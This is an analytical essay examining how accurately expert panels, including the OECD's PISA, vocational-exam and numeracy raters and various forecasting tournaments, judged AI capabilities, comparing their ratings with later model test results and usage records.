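The core group had recommended 70% of the researchers the team wrote to and 77% of those who replied. Baret and colleagues also stress the value of personal referrals, citing the 77%, but the difference in response rates was not statistically significant.

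The fees were modest, at €800 for each of 18 researchers, or €14,400 in total. It is harder to find people who know enough about AI and are willing to spend hours rating test questions, and the OECD would need them again every two to five years. It could shorten the survey by giving each expert only some of the questions, but then it would need more experts to get reliable results. It also couldn't easily send each question to the right specialist, because many questions require knowledge of both language processing and computer vision.

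### Twelve raters or thirty-three

The table shows each group's average confidence that AI could answer the questions.

| Difficulty of question | Core group (12) | New group (33) |
|---|---|---|
| Levels 1 and 2 | 78% | 73% |
| Levels 3 and 4 | 62% | 53% |
| Levels 5 and 6 | 56% | 45% |

The OECD describes these results as similar and concludes that using more experts does not add value. Both groups became less confident as the questions got harder, and opinions varied about as much within each group. But the core group was more confident at every level of difficulty, and the gap grew from 5 points to 11. On the hardest questions, the two averages fell on opposite sides of 50%, so a ministry that wanted a yes-or-no answer would get a different one from each group.

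Chance could explain some of the gap. The standard deviation of the experts' average ratings was about 16 points. We divide that by the square root of the number of experts to estimate how much a panel's average depends on who happened to join. The result is 4.6 points for 12 experts and 2.8 for 33, so the difference between the panels has a typical error of about 5.4 points. A gap of 5 points could easily be due to chance, while one of 11 is about twice the typical error and may be real.

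Small panels are often enough. In the same calculation, nearly tripling the number of experts reduced the error by less than two points. Using simulations and experiments, Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021) similarly find in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts* that five to twelve experts are enough for a fairly stable average. With fewer than five, one outlier can move the result a lot, and above twelve, each extra person adds very little.

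Adding experts to a panel reduces the standard error of the average rating more when the experts disagree more. In the 2021 numeracy round, the standard deviation was 35.1 points, so the standard error was about 10.6 points with eleven experts and would have been 6.1 with 33. But the more precise average would still mostly have reflected how many experts preferred each interpretation of the task, so it would have been of little use for judging what AI can do.

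Adding more experts doesn't correct a mistake that they all share. The core group had recommended 13 of the 18 new researchers, so the second panel's similar ratings are weaker confirmation than ratings from strangers would be. Hanea and colleagues report that peer recommendations do not predict how well people judge uncertain facts, and advise organisers to recruit people of varied backgrounds instead.

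Apart from the difference in panel size, the newcomers included many students, had not worked on the earlier studies, and answered on a continuous scale instead of choosing among five levels of confidence. These differences could have widened or narrowed the gap. The study supports using about a dozen raters for a mostly written test that they all understand the same way, which is a narrower conclusion than the OECD's.

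### Sixteen questions and one model

In 2023 the OECD commissioned AI researchers to run OpenAI's language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on PISA questions. The experts had already rated 16 of the science questions. For comparison with their ratings, the OECD used GPT-3.5, which it says came out in March 2022, before the experts rated the questions. The model answered 12 of the 16 correctly, including all those at Levels 1 and 2.

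| Experts' average rating | GPT-3.5 succeeded | GPT-3.5 failed |
|---|---|---|
| Above 50% | 11 | 2 |
| Below 50% | 1 | 2 |

If we count an average above 50% as a yes, the experts were right on 11 + 2 = 13 questions, or 81%. That is one more than somebody who knew nothing about AI would have got right by answering yes every time (12, or 75%).

The experts gave low ratings to only three of the sixteen questions, and those three included two of the four that the model failed. This could still be luck, since three questions picked at random would include at least two of the four failures about 14% of the time (76 of 560 possible picks). The ratings on the three questions the experts misjudged were fairly close to the cutoff between low and high ratings, at 47%, 55% and 62%.

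The experts may not have needed knowledge of AI, since a teacher who marked the hardest questions "no" might have done as well. GPT-3.5 failed only on questions above Level 2, and the experts' confidence also fell as the questions became harder for students.

Another problem is that the experts rated an imagined system that a well-funded team had adapted to the test, whereas GPT-3.5 was a general model that nobody had adapted to PISA. When GPT-3.5 answers a question correctly, a system built for the test could presumably do so too, which makes the 47% rating a real, if small, mistake. Its failures make two high ratings look wrong and two low ratings look right, but they are much weaker evidence, because the adapted system might have answered those questions correctly.

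That leaves the twelve successes as the only fair test of the ratings. The experts were right on eleven of them, but a rater who always said yes would have been right on all twelve.

GPT-3.5's score may also overstate how well it would have done on new questions of the same kind. The OECD took all the questions from examples it had released from the 2006 and 2015 surveys, so the model's training text could have included them, perhaps with the answers.

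The OECD concludes that experts "can correctly assess the capabilities" of state-of-the-art AI. Later in the same chapter, it calls the comparison "some evidence" that the ratings were valid, which is closer to what sixteen questions can support. The ratings were not badly wrong, and the experts did not dismiss a system that could do most of the test. But the main reason to ask for ratings question by question is to learn which questions AI would fail, and the comparison doesn't show that the experts could tell. It also covers only one, mostly written, test in a well-researched field. Without a similar comparison for numeracy, we can't say whether the ratings were more accurate in the established domain than in the neglected one.

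### GPT models and their successors on PISA

The OECD's direct tests covered more than those sixteen questions. According to the OECD's *Artificial intelligence and education and skills*, GPT-3.5 solved 66% of the science questions and 73% of the reading questions, while GPT-4, released in March 2023, solved 84% and 85%. Both models outperformed the average student in both subjects.

GPT-4 is arguably a closer match than GPT-3.5 to the system the experts had in mind, since it shows what a large commercial project could deliver at about that time. If so, the experts were too cautious. Their average confidence across all the science questions was 61%, well below GPT-4's score of 84%. The two figures measure different things, but a well-calibrated group's average confidence would be close to the share of questions AI could solve.

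The models did much worse in mathematics. The OECD reported that GPT-3.5 solved 35% of a set of PISA tasks in November 2022 and GPT-4 solved 40% in March 2023, compared with 51% for students. Schleicher's *ChatGPT and PISA*, an article for the OECD's education directorate, instead gives 28% for March 2022 and 46% for a year later. Its science figures, 65% and 85%, are almost the same as those in the first account. Direct measures can therefore disagree too, since AI's mathematics score rose by 5 points in one account and by 18 in the other.

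GPT-4 scored low on practical questions for 15-year-olds despite its good results on undergraduate mathematics, likely in part because many PISA questions depend on a picture. *PISA-Bench* (Haller, Barth and colleagues, 2025) collected 122 older PISA questions that should be impossible to answer without the image. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, got 71% of them right in English. The tested models did especially badly on questions about space and geometry, such as counting dice in a stack seen from above, with error rates of 50% to 79% depending on the language.

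Newer models get nearly full marks on written questions. For *mmPISA-bench*, Sapenov and Savelka (2026) gave 25 multiple-choice questions in reading and mathematics to GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, both from November 2025. They asked each question five times in each of 43 languages. When set to reason at length, GPT-5.1 answered 95.7% correctly and Claude Opus 4.5 96.6%.

Their test contains no science, but current models' results on much harder science questions leave little doubt that they can handle the written part of the PISA science test. In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) report that leading models score 85% to 88% on GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level science questions, while specialists in the relevant fields score about 70%. They also warn that any comparison with "human level" depends on which humans took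 the test. For example, a model that outscores the average 15-year-old in mathematics may not outscore adults who use mathematics at work.

A model's score also depends on how it is set up. When Sapenov and Savelka switched off GPT-5.1's extended reasoning, its accuracy on the same questions fell from 95.7% to 78.9%. Even an expert who knows the model well could misjudge its accuracy by about 17 points without knowing which setting was used.

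## Work tasks that AI experts have never done

The computer scientists who rated AI on reading, arithmetic and school science could all have answered the questions themselves. In 2022 the OECD also asked AI experts about work that few of them had ever done, such as moving a patient paralysed on one side from a bed to a wheelchair. An expert rating such a task may not know what current machines can do or what the job involves.

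### Thirteen tasks from vocational exams

Staneva, Rüschoff and Ackerman selected 13 tasks from exams that people in Germany or the United States take to qualify as metalworkers, cosmetologists, office assistants, dental assistants, nurses or technical product designers. Two of the dental tasks were written questions, but most of the others were practical. For example, the cosmetology tasks included a full manicure and a perm, in which the candidate winds hair onto rods.

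They expected exam tasks to cause less confusion than the arithmetic test. Raters had disagreed about how general the imagined system must be in the arithmetic test, whereas a welding exam only requires the system to make a weld.

In July 2022, twelve experts in AI and robotics rated the tasks on the same 0% to 100% scale in an online survey and discussed the results a week later. According to Kalamova's *Assessing AI capabilities on occupational tests*, they were told to judge only the end product, so a machine could work in its own way and with materials adapted to suit it. They could also allow for some applied research to prepare an existing technique for the task.

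The average ratings ranged from 10% to 92%, with the written dental questions among the highest. On nine of the 13 tasks, at least seven of the twelve experts agreed on whether AI could do the task. The majority thought AI could do four of these tasks but not the other five. The four tasks without a majority were the manicure, a weld in sheet aluminium, a 3D computer model, and an analysis of customer complaints from several spreadsheets.

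Kalamova is too generous in calling the nine majorities a "full consensus", because seven out of twelve is weak agreement. If twelve people tossed coins, at least seven coins would land the same way 77% of the time, which would give a majority on about ten of 13 tasks. The experts could also answer "Maybe" or "don't know", which made majorities less likely than with coins. The averages are better evidence that the experts agreed about the easiest and hardest tasks. An average of 92% means that at most one of the twelve answered No, and an average of 10% means that at most one answered Yes.

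They also differed less in overall confidence than the numeracy raters did. Ten of the twelve averaged between 40% and 60% across the 13 tasks. Asking about one job at a time may have reduced the differences, as Staneva, Rüschoff and Ackerman had hoped. But the mix of tasks would have had a similar effect, because anyone who says Yes to naming teeth and No to giving a perm averages near the middle.

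Four of the twelve experts worked on robotics, and they gave higher ratings on average than the other eight. Kalamova warns that this could be chance, and the individual averages support the warning. The highest average, 73%, came from a roboticist, and the lowest, 30%, came from one of the others. If both experts had averaged 50%, the gap between the groups would have been about 8 points smaller.

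The roboticists were especially confident that AI could do the physical side of metalwork and product design, but both groups doubted that it could do the physical work of nursing or giving a perm. Perhaps the roboticists knew about machines that the others had not heard of, or were just more optimistic. Kalamova reports no trial of a robot on these tasks, so we can't tell which group was more accurate.

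Only the ratings of language tasks can be compared with later evidence. The high ratings for the written dental questions seem right. Staneva, Rüschoff and Ackerman cite studies from 2023 in which GPT-4 scored 83.4% on a written neurosurgery exam, compared with a human average of 73.7%, and beat the passing score on practice material for the American medical licensing exam by 20 points. The experts were probably too cautious about ordinary writing. They rated writing concisely and for a particular reader as moderately hard for AI, yet four months later OpenAI released ChatGPT, which the experts later described as more fluent and more sensitive to context than earlier systems. Since they were told to include techniques that researchers had only demonstrated, they may have underrated the AI of July 2022 as well as failing to foresee ChatGPT.

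### Manicures, perms and the length of a description

Kalamova noticed that the experts rated most tasks with short descriptions higher than those with long ones. The manicure, which the OECD described briefly, averaged 35%, while the perm, which it described in detail, averaged 19%. A short description may make a job look easier than it is by leaving out the awkward steps. The instructions for the 3D model, for instance, did not specify the object, so the experts could not tell whether to imagine a cup or a car.

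The short descriptions may also have belonged to easier jobs. Kalamova suggests that a manicure requires less dexterity and raises fewer safety concerns than a perm, because a perm involves handling hair on somebody's head. Examiners also have more to write about a job with more steps, so harder jobs tend to have longer descriptions.

The OECD varied the length of the descriptions to learn how much detail raters need, but it did not give the experts a long and a short version of the same task, so the results can't separate the two explanations. An organiser could separate them by showing half the experts the full exam instructions for the perm and the other half a one-line summary.

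Short task descriptions may also have reduced agreement, because experts could fill in the missing details differently. Consistent with this, the manicure and the 3D model were both among the four tasks without a majority.

### What the experts had to guess

The experts told the OECD that they had often made their own assumptions. The description of the perm did not mention hair type, which affects how long the product must stay on. The experts also did not know whether to imagine a specialised machine or a general-purpose robot, or how orderly its surroundings would be. A robot that works well in a factory, where every part is in a known place, may fail in a salon or a home. The problem of generality had therefore returned in another form, even though each question now concerned a single task.

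Some experts searched the web to find out how people do the work, especially in engineering, cosmetics and nursing. This is sensible, but experts who read different pages may rate different versions of the job, and the organiser won't know which version each had in mind.

Experts who did not know metalwork or cosmetology, even those who specialized in robotics, said they found it hard to match the demands of the job with the abilities of existing robots. A roboticist may know how well a robot hand can hold a soft object without knowing how tightly a stylist has to wind the hair. Elliott, in *Project goals, constraints and next steps*, likewise reports that experts unfamiliar with a job could not easily anticipate what typically goes wrong in it.

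Some of the experts also did not know the latest techniques for controlling robots, and the OECD had given them no guidance on what hardware to assume. The experts said that robots capable of complex manipulation exist but that few people have access to one. An expert who knows of such a robot still has to decide whether its existence means that "AI can do it".

The OECD also listed the steps in each task and asked which ones AI could do independently. The experts found this breakdown very helpful, but it did not settle how to rate the whole task, because errors accumulate. If a robot gets each of ten steps right 95% of the time, and any mistake spoils the result, it completes the job only about 60% of the time. This may be why both groups of experts thought AI could handle the physical side of a manicure, but had an average confidence of only 35% in the whole task.

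### Rating capabilities instead of jobs

When the experts discussed the first survey, they seemed to agree on which abilities each task required and how good AI was at them. So in September 2022 the OECD ran a second survey that asked about abilities directly. It covered nine of the tasks and included videos of the work and a revised analysis of each job.

The OECD borrowed 18 categories of capability, such as sensory perception and fine motor skills, from the consulting firm McKinsey and picked the few that seemed most relevant to each task. For each capability, the experts chose one of three levels to describe current AI and one to describe what the task requires of a human. The OECD then calculated the share of capabilities in which AI matched or exceeded the requirement.

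That share can be misleading. Suppose that moving the patient takes five capabilities, and AI is good enough at all of them except controlling its grip. The score is 80%, but AI still can't move the patient. Kalamova acknowledges that the measure treats all capabilities as equally important. The measure's results resembled those of the first survey for some tasks but not others.

The experts also found the levels vague. One level of dexterity included the example of picking up an egg, but most categories had no such concrete example. Some experts were unsure whether to rate AI's general ability or its ability in the particular job, and many answered "don't know" about AI. Elliott calls the exercise "only a partial success", though the experts generally agreed that thinking about capabilities separately was helpful.

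The second survey also left the original problem unsolved, because the OECD was asking computer scientists how much dexterity a perm requires, which a hairdresser would know better. Videos helped, but they did not always show experts how an instruction became an action. The OECD decided to use such tasks mainly to study how AI might change jobs. Its 2026 measure of occupational exposure compares AI capabilities with job requirements in nine broad areas, according to Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities*.

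### Pairing an AI expert with a task specialist

Some of the experts proposed redesigning tasks around AI with a "dyad" of an AI expert and a specialist in the job. The same pair could also produce ratings. For example, a hairdresser would explain how the work changes with the client's hair, and a roboticist would say whether any robot can cope with that variation. Experts separately suggested that domain specialists and job analysts help write the task descriptions, or that a job analyst be available to answer questions.

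The OECD did not test such pairs in either survey. Two industrial-organisational psychologists joined the group discussions, but neither practised any of the six occupations. Staneva, Rüschoff and Ackerman describe a plan for AI experts, job analysts and psychologists to examine tasks together, again to redesign them.

The case for pairing is strong when each person knows facts the other lacks, as they did here. It is weaker when they disagree about what "can do the task" means, because a hairdresser can't settle whether to imagine a general or a specialised robot. Task specialists may also have a stake in the answer, and Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) note in *Future of Work with AI Agents* that workers worried about their jobs may not answer candidly. The more confident person can also dominate the pair.

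A fair test would assign some tasks to AI experts alone and others to pairs, and compare both sets of ratings with the results of running real systems. It would also need a third group of AI experts who receive a better task description but no partner. Otherwise, any improvement might come from information that the organiser could have written down.

### Two experts per task, 844 tasks

A ministry that wants to know how AI will affect employment needs ratings for hundreds of occupations. In 2013, Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne worked with machine-learning researchers to label 70 occupations as automatable or not. They used a statistical model to extend these labels to 702 occupations and concluded that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation.

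Ten years later, Eloundou and colleagues rated individual tasks from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of what people do in each occupation. They counted a task as "exposed" if a language model could at least halve the time it takes without reducing quality. Both people and GPT-4 rated the tasks. The human raters knew language models well but had experience of few of the occupations. The researchers estimated that language models might affect at least 10% of tasks for 80% of American workers, and at least half of tasks for 19%.

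Many later studies depend on such judgements. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) compares seven models of occupational exposure, and only two of them use records of how people use AI.

Shao and colleagues collected ratings from human experts on a larger scale than the OECD. Between January and May 2025, 52 AI researchers and practitioners rated 844 tasks that people can do on a computer, such as analysing financial statements to decide how risky a loan would be. The tasks came from 104 occupations. At least two experts rated each task from 1 to 5 for how far current AI agents could automate it. They also rated how much human involvement the task needs, from H1 (none) to H5 (essential throughout).

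Shao and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha. They divided the average disagreement between ratings of the same task by the disagreement expected between ratings paired at random from the whole collection, then subtracted the result from 1. Alpha is therefore 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. It was 0.539 for automation and 0.511 for human involvement, so different experts' ratings of the same task differed, on average, a little under half as much as ratings paired at random.

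That is low by the usual standard. *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* (2025) reports an alpha of 0.673 among eight AI models that rated job tasks, and calls this barely high enough for tentative conclusions. Shao and colleagues added reviews when the experts' ratings of a task were too far apart. If the 0.539 includes those reviews, the experts agreed even less when they worked independently.

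Averaging several ratings makes the result more reliable. If we treat alpha as the share of variation that reflects real differences between tasks, the average of *k* ratings has a reliability of *k*α / (1 + (*k* − 1)α). With an alpha of 0.539, this gives 0.70 for two experts and 0.82 for four. To get four ratings for each of the 844 tasks, each expert would have to rate about 65 tasks instead of 32. With a fixed budget, collecting more ratings per task means covering less of the economy.

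The eight AI models in the public-sector study gave different ratings mostly because they interpreted the instructions differently, particularly on when a task requires a human or a physical presence. Vague questions had caused similar trouble for the OECD's human experts.

Shao and colleagues also surveyed 1,500 workers, who rated only tasks they had done themselves. Workers and AI experts chose the same level of human involvement for 26.9% of the tasks. For 47.5%, workers wanted more involvement than the experts thought necessary, and for 25.6% they wanted less. The experts were judging what was technically feasible, while the workers' answers could also reflect how they preferred to work, so these differences don't show that the experts misunderstood the jobs. The study shows that organisers can recruit both kinds of specialist in large numbers, but the workers and experts never discussed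 a task together.

### Comparing ratings with what people use AI for

If people already use AI for a task, a rating that AI can't help with it is probably wrong. Massenkoff and McCrory of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, compared Claude's traffic with the ratings from Eloundou and colleagues. The table combines their figures with the share of all tasks in each category, taken from *Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026).

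| Could AI halve the time? | Share of tasks | Share of Claude use |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, a language model alone | 13.5% | 68% |
| Only with extra software or image processing | 41.4% | 29% |
| No | 45.1% | 3% |

On this evidence, the ratings separate suitable from unsuitable work fairly well. Almost half of all tasks received a No, and these tasks account for only 3% of use. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) finds that the ratings also closely track which occupations report using generative AI in surveys. Ratings of exposure to earlier machine learning do not explain that use, so a rating made for one generation of technology can't be carried over to the next.

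The ratings are much worse at distinguishing among the tasks that AI might do. Mouchel and colleagues measure how often a task that people use Claude for has a higher rating than one they don't use it for, counting ties as half. Random guessing would score 0.5. The 2023 ratings score 0.766 across all tasks, but only 0.543 among those rated at least partly feasible.

Even the 0.766 is partly circular, because Anthropic's measure sets recorded use to zero for any task rated No. Every task with recorded use therefore outranks every task rated No. Of the 3,134 unused tasks in the comparison, 1,528 were rated No. If the rater had guessed at random on the other 1,606, the score would still have been (1,528 + 0.5 × 1,606) / 3,134, or 0.744.

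This comparison is only indirect evidence about human experts, because Mouchel and colleagues tested GPT-4's ratings. Use is also an imperfect measure of capability. Massenkoff and McCrory find that 94% of the work in computing and mathematical occupations is rated as work AI could speed up, but Claude's recorded use covers only 33%. Much of the gap could be due to legal limits, missing software or slow adoption. People may also use AI for a small part of a task, such as drafting a note, without halving the time the whole task takes.

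Estimated exposure depends heavily on how much credit raters give to software that nobody has built yet. The 2023 ratings put 5.5 million American workers in highly exposed occupations if exposure counts only when a language model is enough by itself, and 74.1 million if tasks that need extra software or image processing count in full. Mouchel and colleagues point out that no data can settle which is right. The numeracy raters faced a similar choice about how much development work to assume, but here the choice is stated as a number that readers can change.

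Mouchel and colleagues also ran an experiment relevant to the OECD's puzzle about short descriptions. Seven AI models rated the same tasks with and without additional context, which consisted of news and research passages, facts about the workplace, and instructions to break the task into parts. The context lowered the average score from 0.465 to 0.311 but did not make the models better overall at ranking tasks by recorded use. Raters who know more about a job may therefore become more sceptical about all tasks without getting better at telling which ones AI can do. The experiment changed several things at once and used no human raters, so it supports only a cautious version of Kalamova's first explanation.

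### Comparing ratings with paid work

Tests on real work are a better check than records of use. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents projects that freelancers had done for pay, and the best agent completed fewer than 3% to an acceptable standard. Earlier that year, the experts in the study by Shao and colleagues had judged that AI could do most tasks entirely on its own in 16 of 104 occupations, including computer programmers and travel agents.

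This comparison makes the experts look far too optimistic, but the two studies measured different units of work. A freelance project combines many tasks, and one serious error can make the whole product unusable. GDPval, another test from 2025, used 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, and in some occupations AI's work beat that of human professionals more than half the time. Somerstep, Guha and colleagues (2026), in *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability*, attribute part of the contrast between GDPval and the Remote Labor Index to each test's use of its own custom tasks. An expert who gave the same answer to "can AI do this job?" for both tests could be right about GDPval and wrong about the Remote Labor Index.

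Somerstep and colleagues instead built scenarios from O\*NET tasks in nine occupations and ran one model, Kimi-k2.5, on nearly 5,000 of them. The model usually followed the right sequence of steps, with an average score of 4.08 out of 5, but made only about 60% of the required software calls correctly. An expert who judges the general approach would give a higher rating than one who checks the details. The scores are only a rough guide because the software tools were simulated and an AI model did the grading.

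In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) had people with experience of the work judge AI output. The study covered more than 6,000 tasks that consist at least partly of text, 41 language models and over 60,000 evaluations. The workers judged 60% of the answers good enough to use without changes, 49.7% at least as good as an average worker's, and 27% better than an average worker's. The result again varies by a factor of two depending on what "can do the task" means, but here the researchers defined each standard in advance.

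In this method, task specialists use their knowledge of the task to judge actual output, so they don't have to imagine a system or follow AI research. The method works only when a system exists and can attempt the task cheaply, so it could replace expert ratings for a credit report but not for most of the OECD's physical tasks.

Test results also go out of date. Mertens and colleagues found that leading models' success rate on tasks that take people about an hour and a half rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70% in the third quarter of 2025. Expert ratings that matched the earlier results would have been too low just over a year later.

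### Are ratings worse where few AI applications exist?

In *Where can AI be used?*, Cai, YeckehZaare and colleagues (2026) sorted 13,275 AI software applications by the activity they help with, and found that 92% fell within 6.8% of all work activities. Most of the applications create or handle information, for example by generating images or summarising text. The researchers found none for some activities, such as treating patients or authorising decisions. If the OECD's claim is right, experts should rate AI more reliably on activities inside that 6.8% than on those outside it.

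Records of use are a poor way to test these ratings. Where no application exists, people have little to use, so a No will usually look right and a Yes wrong. For instance, the 2023 ratings list authorising drug refills as a task a language model could greatly speed up. Massenkoff and McCrory never observed Claude doing it, but they still think the rating is correct.

The evaluations by Mertens and colleagues are more informative because they do not depend on whether anyone has adopted AI. Success rates ranged from 49.8% for legal work to 69.0% for installation, maintenance and repair. AI therefore did best on the written part of jobs like motorcycle repair, for which Anthropic recorded no meaningful use of Claude. A rater who assumed that AI does badly wherever few people use it would have been wrong. But Mertens and colleagues tested only tasks for which GPT-4 had predicted a time saving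 of at least 10%, so they could not find tasks that GPT-4 had wrongly ruled out. Such mistakes seem most likely in neglected fields.

The OECD's occupational ratings don't fit the simple claim that experts agree more about AI in established domains than in novel ones. The experts agreed that AI could not do a perm, even though hardly anyone works on hairdressing robots. Robots have welded cars for decades, but the experts were divided over whether AI could weld a single joint in sheet aluminium. They probably disagreed because the task could be either routine factory work or skilled handwork, depending on what the rater assumed about the workshop.

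Elliott better explains when experts agree. They should find it easy to rate work that is far beyond current AI or well within its abilities, and hard to rate work that researchers are actively trying to automate, because not everyone has heard of the latest systems. On this view, experts can easily rate a neglected task as long as AI is far from being able to do it. Their agreement becomes unreliable once a few specialists start making progress on the task, since most panelists would have no reason to follow that work.

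## Mathematics, from neglected field to central one

In 2021 the OECD's experts disagreed about how well AI could do everyday arithmetic, which AI researchers had largely neglected. Five years later AI companies were publishing hundreds of new theorems. If experts had judged poorly because few results were published, expert judgements of AI's mathematical ability should have improved over those years.

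Most of the judgements on record are forecasts, which can be wrong about what AI can do today or about how fast it will improve.

### The MATH forecasts

In *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues collected 12,500 problems from high school mathematics competitions. Each problem has a single final answer, such as 2/3, so a program can mark answers by checking for an exact match. The geometry diagrams are also given as text. The benchmark therefore avoided the pictures and the uncertainty about what the system had to do, both of which had troubled the OECD's numeracy raters.

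The best AI score in August 2021 was 6.9%. Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor whose group had released the dataset, then paid for forecasts of the best score on 30 June of each of the next four years. The forecasts came from Hypermind, a platform where professional forecasters earn money for accurate probabilities. They expected 12.7% for 2022. *AI Forecasting One Year In* (Steinhardt, 2022) reported that the actual score was 50.3%, far out in the tail of their predictions. Google's Minerva, which appeared on the day of the deadline, achieved that score.

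The forecasters also predicted scores on three other benchmarks, and their errors went in both directions. They expected 57% on MMLU, the 57-subject test that GPT-3 had taken, and the best model got 68%. Their forecasts were somewhat too low on a video test and somewhat too high on a test of whether models can withstand images altered to fool them.

The 6.9% was public, so the error on MATH was purely one of forecasting, though a shortage of published results may have contributed. One reader of Steinhardt's post recalled that only two models had results on MATH when the forecasters made their predictions, and argued that with so little data they should have allowed for a much wider range of scores. The same reader noted that the best score on an older language benchmark had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year.

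Hypermind's software limited how wide a range forecasters could enter, which explains part of the miss. But Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a forecast without this limit from Samotsvety, a group with a good record and a particular interest in AI. Samotsvety gave only about a one in four chance that the best score in 2026 would be above 50.3%, the score Minerva reached in 2022.

Steinhardt suspected that most machine-learning researchers would have done even worse. He himself had thought the Hypermind forecasts were too ambitious, and at least one person had told his group the dataset was pointless because the problems were far beyond any model. These were recollections of casual remarks, though, and a year later he partly changed his mind.

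By then Steinhardt had written down his own forecast. He based it on a list of the known ways to improve a model's mathematics and an estimate of how many points each might add, much as the OECD's raters had to do for their imagined systems. *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (Steinhardt, 2023) reported that the best score in June 2023 was 69.6%, a little below the middle of his range. This time the score also fell within the range of Hypermind's forecasters. Forecasting the same test one year ahead had become manageable because forecasters could build on Minerva's methods and results.

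Longer-range forecasts were less accurate. In 2021, the Hypermind forecasters predicted a score of just over 50% on the MATH dataset for mid-2025, which Steinhardt found surprisingly high. The Metaculus question *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (Barnett, 2021) closed on 1 January 2025 with an answer of 94.8%.

### Olympiad gold

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, 169 people made forecasts on subjects that included AI, climate change and pandemics. Some were experts in those subjects, and others were superforecasters, whom *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) defines as people with outstanding accuracy in earlier forecasting competitions, mostly on geopolitics. The two groups also tried to persuade each other.

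One forecasting question was when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest in which the world's best school students write full proofs. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. The table, based on the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, shows how likely each group of forecasters had thought this and three other results were.

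| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |

The experts came closer than the superforecasters on all four forecasts, but neither group did well on the Olympiad. A common penalty for a forecast is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where an event that happened counts as 1. For Olympiad gold, the experts' penalty is (1 − 0.086)² = 0.84 and the superforecasters' is 0.95. An uninformed guess of 50% would have scored 0.25. The four errors are not independent, because anyone who underestimated language models in general would have missed all four.

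The experts' smaller errors on AI may reflect a general tendency among specialists to expect their own technologies to advance quickly, rather than their knowledge of AI. Such optimism would make them look well informed only when their field does advance quickly. In the same tournament, climate experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The climate experts were also further off than the superforecasters on how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air.

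In the tournament's first stage, around July 2022, the superforecasters gave only a 5% chance that the best MATH score in 2024 would be above 55%, although Minerva had already scored 50.3%. Steinhardt attributes the low forecast to their missing that result, perhaps for lack of time. They raised their forecast considerably in the second stage. The AI experts had started higher, possibly just because they had heard of Minerva. If so, the specialised knowledge that mattered was one recent score, which an organiser could have put in the briefing.

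Over all 38 questions with known answers, the Institute found that superforecasters and experts working in their own fields were almost equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, assuming no change and assuming that the current trend continues. The rules did well partly because many questions were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. MATH was an exception, since a forecaster who assumed no change in 2021 would have predicted 6.9% for June 2022 and done even worse than Hypermind.

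### The Millennium Prize question

The Institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly collects forecasts from AI scientists, staff of AI companies, economists and policy specialists, as well as from superforecasters and members of the public. In August and September 2025, a few weeks after the Olympiad result, it asked about the Millennium Prize Problems. The Clay Mathematics Institute has offered a million dollars for each of these seven problems since 2000, and mathematicians had solved only one by then.

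In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts gave a median forecast of a 10% chance that AI would solve, or substantially assist in solving, one of the Millennium Prize Problems by 2027, rising to 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. About a year later, on 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to one of the seven problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, as Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) records. OpenAI had written the result in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

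Computer scientists, economists, superforecasters and the public had given much the same answers to this question, so no group can have been much more accurate than the others, and knowing about AI did not help on average. The experts varied widely in their opinions, with a quarter giving at least a 50% chance for 2030 and another quarter giving 10% or less.

Part of that spread came from the wording. Some forecasters noted that the Clay Institute waits at least two years after publication before awarding a prize, and concluded that 2027 was almost impossible whatever AI could do. Others disagreed about how much help counts as "substantially assist".

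The experts' written reasons also show how a sound rating can lead to a poor forecast. One expert wrote that current AI did not seem able to do this kind of creative mathematics at all, and that its new results would be easy for a leading mathematician. That may well have been a fair rating of the published systems in September 2025, but the expert mistakenly treated it as evidence about 2027. Others argued that AI would need an entirely new architecture, and similar claims about what current methods can never do recur throughout the low forecasts.

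Optimists often cited the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that the company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, perhaps within a year and a half. Sceptics tended to ignore the remark or dismiss it as corporate promotion. One of them preferred to cite the president of the Clay Institute, who said in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about the problems. A different company produced a solution 20 months after the first statement and 15 months after the second. The DeepMind head's forecast was much closer despite his commercial interest, perhaps because he had seen unpublished work.

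That fits a wider pattern Todd (2026) found in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, which compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. What the leaders promised in six months typically took six to 18 months.

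Specialists do sometimes overestimate AI progress. *AI 2027*, a scenario by forecasters who follow AI closely, included numerical predictions for 2025. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked them in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and found that progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%.

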